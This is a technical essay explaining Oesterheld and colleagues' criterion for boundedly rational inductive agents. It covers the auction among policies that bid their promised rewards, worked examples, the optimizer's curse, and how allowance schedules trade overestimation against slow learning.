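A causal decision theorist would defend both agents because the option they choose pays more whatever the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but they also give a variant where this defence is unavailable. If $a_2$ pays the same as $a_1$ for any given prediction, every policy has zero regret, although always taking $a_1$ earns 0.75 and always taking $a_2$ earns 0.25. The agent gives up nothing by taking $a_1$, yet by a regret standard the two policies are equally good.

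These examples count against low regret as a definition of rational choice. They count less against randomisation as a way of testing options, which works well as long as payoffs don't depend on how likely the agent is to choose each option. Oesterheld and colleagues object only to requiring randomisation. They conjecture that logical inductors with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build agents that satisfy the criterion they propose, which doesn't use counterfactual rewards.

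## How does a boundedly rational inductive agent decide which policies to trust?

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that uses only the rewards an agent has received, comparing each with a forecast of that reward. In each round, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and gets a reward between 0 and 1, which we can read as a payment of up to a dollar. The theory doesn't define a value for the options the agent doesn't choose, so regret can't be measured.

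### Promises, tests and records

In round $t$ the agent chooses an option and states an **estimate** $e_t$ of the reward it will get. A policy likewise outputs an option, its **recommendation**, and a reward for taking that option, its **promise** $h_t$. In this section, a policy is efficiently computable if a program can compute it in time $O(g(t))$, for a fixed function $g$. The agent considers some class of policies, such as all the efficiently computable ones.

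The agent **rejects** a policy in every round where the policy's promise exceeds the agent's estimate, whether or not the agent follows the policy's recommendation. For example, if a policy recommends an option and promises 90 cents, and the agent takes that option but expects 60 cents, the agent has still rejected the policy.

A **test set** for a policy is a set $M$ of rounds in which the agent took the option that the policy recommended. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the policy's **record** on $M$ after $T$ rounds is

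$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

If a policy promises 90 cents and a test yields 20, its record falls by 70 cents. A policy that keeps its promises exactly has a record of zero on every test set.

The agent **covers** a policy if it rejects the policy only finitely often, or if the policy has a test set on which its record, read at the rounds of rejection, falls towards minus infinity. A **boundedly rational inductive agent**, or BRIA, covers every policy in its class and does not overestimate on average in the limit:

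$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

Either condition alone is trivial to meet. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating zero, however badly it chooses, and it can avoid rejecting any policy by always estimating a dollar, since no policy can promise more. To meet both conditions, the agent has to reject policies that promise too much, and it can keep rejecting them only if tests show that they earn less than they promise.

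The criterion doesn't require an agent to test a policy that never promises more than the agent expects. For example, if the options pay 1/3 and 2/3 of a dollar, an agent that already expects 2/3 doesn't need to test a policy that recommends the smaller payment, even if the policy accurately promises 1/3.

### An auction among policies

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by describing an auction that produces one. Each policy has an account of notional money, and each round has four steps:

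1. Every policy bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every policy gets an allowance, whether or not it won.

Each policy's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the average total allowance per round across all policies must tend to zero, which stops the agent from overestimating on average. Giving policy $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$ satisfies both requirements.

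The idea of letting rules bid for control is much older. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces it to John Holland's "bucket brigade", where simple rules bid to post messages, and to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, where programs buy the right to act and collect the reward.

Suppose one option always pays 60 cents and the other always pays 20. An honest policy recommends the 60-cent option and promises 60 cents. A boastful policy recommends the 20-cent option and promises 90. Both start with a dollar, and after round $t$ each gets an allowance of $10/t$ cents.

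| Round | Honest policy's wealth | Honest bid | Boastful policy's wealth | Boastful bid | Agent's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $1.10 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 3 | $1.15 | $0.60 | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 4 | $1.18 | $0.60 | $0.48 | $0.48 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 5 | $1.21 | $0.60 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
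| 12 | $1.30 | $0.60 | $0.602 | $0.602 | $0.602 | $0.20 |

The boastful policy wins the first auction and loses 70 cents on it. It can then no longer afford to bid what it promises, so the honest policy wins the next ten rounds. The allowances rebuild the boastful policy's wealth until it has just enough to win again in round 12. Its next wins come in round 629 and around round 34,000. Each of the first three tests lowers its record by 70 cents, to −$2.10 after the third, because the record always counts the full promise of 90 cents, even when the policy could bid only 60.

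The honest policy pays 60 cents and receives 60 cents each time, so it survives without making a profit. A policy that recommended the same option but promised only 55 cents would gain 5 cents whenever it won, but it cannot win while the honest policy is bidding 60. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares this to a market where enough competition removes profit margins.

### Why a policy's record falls if the agent keeps rejecting it

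Suppose the agent rejects a policy infinitely often. If the policy won only finitely many auctions, its wealth would only grow after the last win and would eventually stay above a dollar. From then on, the policy could always bid its full promise. The agent's estimate is the highest bid, so it is never lower than a promise the policy can afford, and the rejections would stop. The policy must therefore win infinitely often, and its wins form an infinite test set.

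Let $A_T$ be the policy's starting wealth plus the allowances it has received before round $T$. Its wealth is $A_T$ plus its net earnings from auctions. If the agent rejects the policy in round $T$, the policy's wealth must be below its promise, and so below a dollar, which puts its net earnings below $1 - A_T$. Its record on this test set before round $T$ is no higher than its net earnings, because the record subtracts the full promise where the auction charged only the bid. Since $A_T$ grows without limit, the record falls without limit.

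For instance, once a policy has received $50 in this way, the agent can keep rejecting it only if its test results have fallen short of its promises by more than $49 in total.

The allowance also means that the agent never permanently rejects a policy. A good policy may do badly in its first hundred tests through bad luck, and it will still get more chances. But the agent must also keep returning to bad policies. A logical inductor can try out a new trader with little effect, because a trader with little money barely moves the prices, but an agent has to take an option fully or not at all. Oesterheld points out to Filan that someone can ignore a forecaster and still learn whether the forecasts were right, but if they ignore advice to exercise more, they never find out whether it was good advice.

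### A lower limit on average reward

Suppose that in every round some option $a_t$ pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can pick out the option and compute $L_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all efficiently computable policies then earns at least $L_t$ on average:

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} (r_t - L_t) \ge 0.$$

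The proof considers the policy that always recommends $a_t$ and promises $L_t$. Whenever the agent tests this policy, the reward is at least $L_t$, so the policy's record is never negative. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least $L_t$. Because the agent does not overestimate on average, its long-run average reward must be at least the average of its estimates, and therefore at least the average of $L_t$. The agent need not take $a_t$ if it finds something at least as good.

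In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, $a_0$ guarantees 50 cents, so a BRIA must average at least 50 cents. $a_1$ pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take $a_0$ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A policy that recommends $a_1$ and promises a dollar because the agent usually takes $a_0$ loses its whole bid each time it wins.

The same reasoning applies to the version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent minimises its regret by earning 25 cents instead of 75. If the agent's choice is deterministic and the predictor foresees it, $a_1$ pays 75 cents whenever the agent takes it. The policy that recommends $a_1$ and promises 75 cents keeps its promise, so a BRIA learns to take $a_1$. It also learns to buy nothing from the seller with two boxes. Declining guarantees the buyer that he loses nothing, while buying loses 25 cents on average, so he cannot keep buying in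 any fixed proportion of rounds. (The rewards need rescaling to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Oesterheld and colleagues describe this result as an immunity to schemes for extracting money. It is weaker than a logical inductor's immunity because it concerns only the average loss. Each time the boastful policy wins, the agent loses 40 cents compared with the better option. The policy wins infinitely often, so the total loss grows without limit even though the average loss tends to zero.

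### Betting on digits of π

Now suppose the agent chooses in each round $t$ between a ticket that pays a dollar if the $2^t$-th binary digit of π is 1 and a sure payment $x_t$, which alternates between 30 and 70 cents. If half of these digits are ones and nobody can predict them, an agent that always takes the sure payment averages 50 cents, and so does one that always takes the ticket. The best strategy is to take the ticket when the sure payment is 30 cents and the sure payment when it is 70, which averages 60 cents.

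A BRIA learns this strategy partly because of how it must treat a policy that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Following this policy always yields the promised amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$.

The other policy recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than it is worth, say 49 cents. If the agent's choice of when to test this policy has nothing to do with the digits, each test raises the record by a cent on average. The record then rises without limit, so the agent can reject the policy only finitely often. The same holds for any promise below 50 cents.

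The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed 50 cents in the rounds with a sure payment of 30 cents, and 70 cents in the others. To avoid overestimating, it must earn 60 cents on average. With unpredictable digits, it can do so only by following the best strategy in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The digits of π are only assumed to be unpredictable. Nobody has proved that π is normal, which in base ten means that every block of $k$ digits appears with long-run frequency $10^{-k}$. *Can π generate itself?* (2026), an analysis of 314 trillion digits, still calls this a central open question. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that every block of thirteen digits appears within the first 294.4 trillion decimal places, but no finite count can settle whether π is normal. Even a proof of normality would not show that the digits are unpredictable, because the number 0.123456789101112…,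 which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base ten and has digits that are easy to work out.

### Pseudorandom payoffs

The general theorem therefore defines randomness in terms of prediction. A sequence of payoffs $y_t$ is random with means $\mu_t$, relative to a time limit $h(t)$, if the average of $y_t - \mu_t$ tends to zero on every infinite set of rounds that a program running within that limit can select in advance. This is a computationally bounded form of an idea from Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church, and it resembles the pseudorandomness in *Logical Induction*.

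If a BRIA runs in time $O(h(t))$ and some option's payoffs are random in this sense with efficiently computable means $\mu_t$, the agent earns at least $\mu_t$ on average in the limit. The proof uses the policy that promises $\mu_t - \varepsilon$. The agent's program determines when to test that policy, so the set of tests is one of the selections that the definition covers. The payoffs on the tests therefore average $\mu_t$, and the policy's record rises by about $\varepsilon$ per test.

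The payoffs have to look random to the agent, not just to the policies, which may have less computing time. An agent that could foresee the digits of π could test the ticket policy only on rounds where the digit is 0. The policy's record would then get worse, and the agent would have an excuse to reject a policy that is right on average.

For payoffs that are truly random and independent, the law of large numbers gives the same result with probability 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version for payoffs of 0 or 1 that look like fair coin tosses to every efficient gambler. If the agent averaged less than 50 cents, a gambler could bet a small, fixed fraction of their money on 0 each time the agent tested the policy that recommends this option, and their money would grow without limit. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient gambler can do so.

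### The agent must out-compute its policies

The auction takes little computation beyond running the policies. Infinitely many policies eventually need an allowance, but the agent can add them one at a time and ignore each one until it joins. If policy $i$ joins in round $2^i$, only 19 policies take part in round one million. The agent runs those 19, finds the highest bid and updates their balances.

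An agent can thus cover every policy computable in time $O(g(t))$ while running in time $O(g(t)\,q(t))$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as we like, as long as it is quick to compute. The auction only has to pick the largest of a few numbers, which is far easier than MarketMaker's search for prices.

The agent can't avoid the extra time altogether. Suppose a BRIA ran in time $O(g(t))$, and that in infinitely many rounds it had at least two options and estimated less than a dollar. Its class would include a contrarian policy that, in those rounds, runs the agent's program, recommends an option the agent does not take, and promises a dollar. In all other rounds the policy promises nothing.

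The agent rejects the contrarian infinitely often but never tests it in a round where the contrarian promises a reward above zero. Tests in the other rounds cannot lower the contrarian's record, because no reward is less than zero. The agent therefore fails to cover a policy in its own class, which contradicts the assumption that it is a BRIA. The trader that computes a logical inductor's prices for the day uses the same trick, and both constructions show that a learner needs more computing time than the rules it must withstand.

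### Why policies must state promises

A simpler theory would drop the promises and have the agent follow whichever policies have brought high rewards. Psychologists call this idea the law of effect, by which animals tend to repeat responses that bring them satisfaction. Applied to policies, it fails when the policies are tested unevenly.

An agent can come to prefer a worse policy to "pick the largest" if it tests "pick the largest" only on the list {0.3, 0.4}, where it earns 0.4, and the worse policy on {0.6, 0.9}, where it earns 0.6. Testing one policy in odd rounds and the other in even rounds can also mislead the agent, because rewards may depend on whether the round is odd or even.

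Promises solve the problem because the agent compares each reward with what the policy promised for that round. "Pick the largest" can promise 0.4 on the low list and 0.9 on the high one. Even if the agent tests it only on low lists, its rewards match its promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting its promise of 0.9 on high lists. The agent's estimate for high lists must rise to 0.9, and it can earn that much only by picking 0.9. The worse policy may also have a perfect record, but it loses the auction on the high list because it promises only 0.6.

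A policy can also specialise by bidding zero in rounds outside its competence. For example, the copying hypothesis that kept losing weight in the Bayesian mixture could enter an auction as a policy that bids high on the even-numbered bits and zero on the rest. By contrast, Oesterheld explains to Filan that standard regret-minimising methods generally learn only which expert is best overall.

### Two agents facing each other

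When two BRIAs play the same game against each other every round, the criterion guarantees each of them only its maximin payoff, the most that a fixed move can secure whatever the other player does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get 60 cents if they cooperate and 30 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator nothing, the maximin payoff is 30 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that for any pattern of joint play giving both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are BRIAs whose play converges arbitrarily close to that pattern. To get near-constant cooperation, both agents can always estimate 40 cents and cooperate in most rounds. At random moments, one of them tests the policies that promise it more than 40 cents while the other defects. These tests yield at most 30 cents, so the policies' records fall and the agents may keep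 rejecting them. Cooperation is therefore compatible with the criterion, but the agents in the proof are designed to produce it. Exact copies cooperate more naturally, since neither can defect alone, but Oesterheld tells Filan that the agents in his own experiments generally learned to defect.

### Short horizons, slow learning and incoherence

The criterion is myopic, so a BRIA learns to take a blue box that pays a dollar today even if doing so lowers every reward for the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggests that policies could instead promise the discounted total of future rewards. But a policy with a hundred-step plan could then lose the auction to a foolish bidder halfway through, and it would have to bid less to allow for that.

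Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe an auction for problems with many steps, in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A policy can then profit by leaving its successor in a good position. But a rival can still capture part of a good plan's value. Suppose a plan will pay 90 or 30 cents depending on a coin toss, so it is worth 60 on average. If the only rival waits for the toss and buys the position for 61 cents when the payoff will be 90, the planner gets 61 or 30 cents. That averages 45.5, so the planner can't afford to bid 60 at the start. Several informed rivals would bid the price up towards 90 cents and largely remove the problem.

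The theory also sets no limit on how long an agent takes to become reasonable. As with logical inductors, changing a BRIA's choices and estimates in the first million rounds leaves it a BRIA if later rounds stay the same. In the auction, the speed depends mainly on how soon a good policy gets enough money to win and how much money bad policies get in the meantime. With an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ and no starting wealth, the tenth policy needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds before it can bid 50 cents. Larger allowances would let it bid that much sooner but would also pay for more tests of bad policies.

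Finally, a BRIA need not have coherent beliefs. Each round it only estimates the reward for its own choice, and the criterion does not require these estimates to be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. Suppose the agent must name the most it would pay each day for a ticket on a fair coin toss. It will learn to answer 50 cents nearly all the time, but some policies recommend paying a full dollar and promise a high reward, so the agent must try that answer infinitely often. A logical inductor's prices for these tickets would converge to 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could give their agents the coherence of a logical inductor.

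## How much overestimation can an agent allow as its set of policies grows?

An agent that estimates its reward at a dollar in every round covers every policy without testing any of them. So if it is offered a choice between 50 cents and nothing, it can choose nothing every time. Only the condition on overestimation rules this agent out, since its estimates exceed its rewards by a dollar a round.

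Oesterheld and colleagues require an agent's average overestimation to be zero or less in the limit. An agent could miss that target by a few cents, and missing it becomes easier as its set of policies grows.

### What a small excess costs

Suppose an agent covers every efficiently computable policy, but its average overestimation may be as high as $d$ in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} (e_t - r_t) \le d.$$

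Suppose also that in each round some option, which an efficient program can pick out, pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can compute $L_t$. The agent's total shortfall against this guarantee splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t \le T} (L_t - r_t) = \sum_{t \le T} (L_t - e_t) + \sum_{t \le T} (e_t - r_t).$$

Because the agent covers the policy that recommends the option and promises $L_t$, its estimate is below $L_t$ in only finitely many rounds. The sum of $L_t - e_t$ therefore has a finite upper limit, which becomes negligible when we divide by $T$. The remaining sum is the cumulative overestimation, whose average is at most $d$ in the limit. Hence

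$$\liminf_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \le T} (r_t - L_t) \ge -d.$$

A guarantee of $L$ per round thus weakens to $L - d$. This follows from the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues, although they state only the case $d = 0$.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose one option pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, and an agent always estimates a dollar but takes the option that pays nothing in one round out of ten. The agent covers every policy, and on average it overestimates by 10 cents per round and earns 90 cents, which is exactly $L - d$. When $d$ is at least $L$, the bound is trivial because rewards are never negative.

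A positive $d$ can give an exploiter a permanent income. The seller with two boxes gains an average of 25 cents from each purchase, and the buyer can always decline. If the buyer's estimates are too high by an average of 5 cents a day, he can buy on up to a fifth of days without violating the bound, so the seller can collect an average of 5 cents a day forever.

Tolerating some overestimation does not much reduce the computation the agent needs, either. The argument from the contrarian policy, which recommends whatever the agent will not choose, uses only coverage. An agent could therefore avoid the extra computation only by estimating a dollar in all but finitely many of the rounds where it has a choice, which would make it the useless agent from the start of this section.

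### Why the highest of many promises is too high

An agent can overestimate even when each policy's promises are right on average. If it adopts the highest of many noisy promises, it will usually pick one that is too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who relies on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

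Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that choosing this way never leads to underestimation on average. Let $v_i$ be the true value of alternative $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. If $i^*$ has the highest estimate and $i'$ is truly the best, then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \ \ge\ \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \ \ge\ \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

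The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds $v_{i'}$, and the right one because no estimate exceeds $\tilde v_{i^*}$. The last expression is zero on average, so the chosen estimate is on average at least as high as the value it estimates.

The excess grows with the number of alternatives. For equally good ones, it is 1.54 standard deviations with ten alternatives and 2.51 with a hundred, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula

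$$\bigl(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942\bigr)^4,$$

which comes to 3.24 for a thousand alternatives and 4.87 for a million. The growth is slow, but it has no upper limit.

This can turn a good agent into a bad one. Suppose one policy recommends an option that always pays 50 cents and promises exactly that. Another $N$ policies recommend an option that always pays 40 cents, and their promises have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 cents, redrawn each round. An agent that followed the highest promise would get the following results.

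| Noisy policies | Average of the highest noisy promise | Chance that the accurate policy promises most | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.7 cents | 79% | 47.9 cents |
| 100 | 52.5 cents | 10% | 41.0 cents |
| 1,000 | 56.2 cents | About 1 in 10 billion | 40.0 cents |

None of the added policies is biased, yet together they cost the agent almost the whole benefit of the better option.

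Equal true values are the worst case. For two alternatives whose values differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations, a short calculation gives an average excess of $e^{-\Delta^2/4}/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 0.56 when they are equal, 0.44 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$. With a wide gap, the better alternative nearly always has the higher estimate, so there is little selection for lucky errors. (Smith and Winkler's original figures for three unequal alternatives were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction in which the excess still shrinks as the values separate.)

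Shared errors also reduce overestimation. Suppose the estimates for two equally good alternatives are each equally likely to be 10 cents too high or 10 cents too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate is 5 cents too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the average excess is zero. A thousand policies whose estimates all rely on one flawed calculation therefore add much less overestimation than a thousand policies with unrelated estimates would.

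### Correcting the promises

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the true values. If true values typically vary around 40 cents by as much as the errors do, an estimate of 56 cents should be lowered to 48, halfway to 40. Choosing the highest corrected estimate removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right.

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. One answer is to estimate them from the alternatives themselves with a hierarchical Bayesian model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, finds this approach both in Smith and Winkler's paper and in an article published a year later. Ben-Haim instead proposes setting a minimum acceptable result, then choosing the option whose estimate could be most wrong before the result fell below it.

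The auction among policies needs no prior over how good the policies are. In the example with 40 and 50 cents, a noisy policy can win only by bidding at least 50 cents, and it then receives 40 cents. Its promises are accurate on average over all rounds but at least 10 cents too high in the rounds it wins. To stop losing money, it has to lower its promises until they are accurate in the rounds it wins.

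If it doesn't, its record on those rounds falls without limit as the tests continue, so the agent may keep rejecting it. The damage it can do in the meantime depends on how much money it has to lose.

### Paying for overestimates out of the allowance

Oesterheld and colleagues turn this observation into an exact account. Their policies start with nothing and receive an allowance $A(n,i)$, the amount paid to policy $i$ in round $n$. Money otherwise enters or leaves the accounts only when a winner pays its bid $e_t$ and receives the reward $r_t$. After $T$ rounds, the policies' combined wealth is therefore

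$$\sum_{n \le T} \sum_i A(n,i) \;-\; \sum_{t \le T} (e_t - r_t).$$

No policy can bid more than its account holds, and no reward is negative, so no account falls below zero. The cumulative overestimation is therefore at most the total allowance.

The earlier auction between the honest and boastful policies illustrates the account. By the end of round 12, the two policies have received about $2.62 in allowance, including their starting money, and hold about $1.52. The $1.10 difference is the agent's cumulative overestimation, 70 cents from the first round and 40 cents from the twelfth.

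If the allowance for policy $i$ in round $n$ is $1/(n\,i^2)$, the allowances for all policies in that round add up to $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, divided by $n$. After 1,000 rounds the total is about $12.30, or 1.2 cents a round. After a million rounds it is about $23.70, or 0.002 cents a round. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about $3.79 to the total.

If policy $i$ receives nothing until after round $i$, as in a version that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest for computable agents, the limit is about $2.40 lower in the long run, at $9.90 after 1,000 rounds and $21.30 after a million.

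These limits do not depend on how noisy the promises are or how many policies there are. The list of policies can be infinite because the allowances in each round have a finite sum.

### When newcomers cost too much

Suppose one new policy joins each round with an endowment of 10 cents. After $T$ rounds the total endowment is $0.1T$ dollars, which is enough to cover an overestimate of 10 cents a round forever.

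Newcomers could cause a loss of nearly this size. If one option pays 9 cents and the other pays nothing, each newcomer can recommend the worthless option and bid its 10 cents. It outbids a policy that accurately promises 9 cents, then loses its 10 cents. The next newcomer does the same, so the agent never earns anything.

When the good option pays 50 cents, 10 cents is too little to outbid an accurate policy. But if one newcomer arrived every five rounds with 51 cents, the agent could waste one round in five. It would then average 40 cents a round instead of 50, although the newcomers' money still averages about 10 cents a round.

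A single endowment is also not enough for coverage, because a newcomer that loses its 10 cents may never be able to bid again. A small continuing allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ would fix this without changing the average cost in the limit. The agent would then cover every policy with $d = 0.1$, so its guarantee would be $L - 0.1$.

To reduce $d$ to zero, the allowances must satisfy the auction's two conditions, an unlimited total for each policy and a vanishing average per round:

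$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} A(n,i) = \infty \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} A(n,i) \to 0.$$

Making the overall total finite would restrict later policies too much. For example, an allowance of $1/(n^2 i^2)$ would keep cumulative overestimation below $2.71, but the tenth policy would receive less than 2 cents over all time, so it could never bid 50 cents, however good its advice.

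### Admitting policies slowly means learning late

Many schedules satisfy the two conditions. In the table below, policy $i$ receives $a(n)/i^2$ dollars in round $n$, and the last two columns give the number of rounds before a policy has received 50 cents.

| $a(n)$ | Most overestimation in a million rounds | Average per round | Wait for policy 3 | Wait for policy 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n \ln n)$, from round 2 | $5.63 | 0.0006 cents | About $5 \times 10^{17}$ | About $10^{10^{21}}$ |
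| $1/n$ | $23.70 | 0.002 cents | 51 | About $3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $3,288 | 0.33 cents | 9 | 662 |
| $1/10$ | $164,493 | 16 cents | 45 | 500 |

The constant allowance in the last row violates the condition that the average must tend to zero. It funds the tenth policy only slightly sooner than an allowance that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which meets the condition.

A small limit on overestimation can therefore be misleading. Suppose the tenth policy accurately promises 50 cents. It never loses money in the auction, so the agent can reject it only until its allowances reach 50 cents. With $a(n) = 1/\sqrt{n}$, that takes 662 rounds, during which the agent loses at most $331. It loses at most $3,288 through overestimation in the first million rounds. Together, these losses average less than 0.4 cents a round over the million rounds.

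With $a(n) = 1/n$, overestimation over the same million rounds costs at most $23.70. But the tenth policy has received only 14 cents by the end, so the agent's estimate may still be 36 cents too low. The more generous schedule looks better for any horizon someone might care about. The $1/n$ schedule is preferable only if the good policies come very early in the list or the number of rounds is enormous.

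The timing of each policy's admission matters as well as the size of its endowment. If newcomers still bring 10 cents each but policy $i$ joins in round $i^2$, only a thousand join in the first million rounds, and their endowments average 0.01 cents a round. The hundredth policy joins in round 10,000 on this schedule, but in about round $10^{30}$ if policy $i$ joins in round $2^i$ instead.

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) describes the same trade-off for agents that choose among hypotheses about how their environment works. The agent keeps a finite working set of hypotheses, acts on whichever one predicts the highest reward, and discards those that its observations contradict. It draws new ones from an infinite list that includes the true hypothesis.

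A budget $N(t)$ controls how fast the set grows. The agent adds a hypothesis only if its hypotheses have disagreed about the reward for its chosen action in fewer than $N(t)$ rounds. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, in a deterministic environment, the agent's average number of errors tends to zero if $N(t)$ grows without limit, $N(t)/t$ tends to zero, and the agent delays additions whenever it has already introduced more than $N(t)$ hypotheses.

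A budget that grows more slowly lowers the error rate after the true hypothesis has joined, but makes the agent wait longer for that hypothesis to join. With $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, for example, the thousandth hypothesis cannot join until about round one million. As Sunehag and Hutter point out, the agent usually has no way to know whether it has already added the true hypothesis, so it cannot tell when to stop adding more.

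Random environments are harder for their agent. A new hypothesis can disagree with the others for a long time before there is enough evidence to decide between them, and Sunehag and Hutter have no limit on how long, so they do not prove that the average error vanishes in that case. The auction handles randomness more easily because a policy's overestimates can never cost more than the money it has received. The auction also doesn't need any policy on the list to be true or even good, although its guarantees are only as strong as the promises that some policy can keep.

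### A limited total or a vanishing average

A standard logical inductor limits each trader's total profit, but the boastful policy can make an agent's total loss grow without limit. With some options, every BRIA's total loss must grow without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 50 cents and the other always pays nothing. An accurate policy recommends the first option and promises 50 cents, while an inaccurate policy recommends the second and promises a dollar.

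The accurate policy's record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate eventually stays at or above 50 cents. If the agent also rejected the foolish policy only finitely often, its estimate would eventually be a dollar in every round. It would then overestimate by at least 50 cents each time, which the criterion forbids.

The agent must therefore reject the foolish policy infinitely often, and its tests must push that policy's record towards minus infinity. Each test lowers the record by only a dollar, so there must be infinitely many tests. Each test costs the agent 50 cents compared with the better option, so the total loss is infinite. This follows from the definitions of Oesterheld and colleagues, and no allowance schedule can prevent it, though a schedule can make the tests rarer.

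Prediction does not have this problem because a forecaster can score every hypothesis in every round, including those it ignores. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) shows that, on every sequence of outcomes, the total log loss of Solomonoff's uncomputable mixture exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

A logical inductor can likewise test a trader with tiny bets, so one fixed budget for each copy of the trader is enough. But an agent cannot take only part of an option, so a policy needs an allowance for overestimation that never runs out.

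A BRIA may be less exposed in practice than the word "unlimited" suggests. The boastful policy's allowance shrinks over the rounds, so its wins become about 55 times rarer with each win. At 40 cents a win, the policy costs the agent only about $3.20 in the first trillion rounds.

The standard logical inductor's limit on losses to the twentieth trader on its list, with a one-dollar budget, is $6,291,456. If a BRIA uses the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$ and the policy that promises the guaranteed payoff comes first in its list, the limit on its total loss would take more than $10^{1{,}600{,}000}$ rounds to reach that amount. The BRIA's limit also covers losses to all policies together, whereas the inductor's applies to one trader at a time.

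These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict what either system would lose in practice. The BRIA's figure also depends heavily on the good policy's position in the list. If that policy came tenth, most of the agent's losses could come from the long wait before the policy could bid its full promise.
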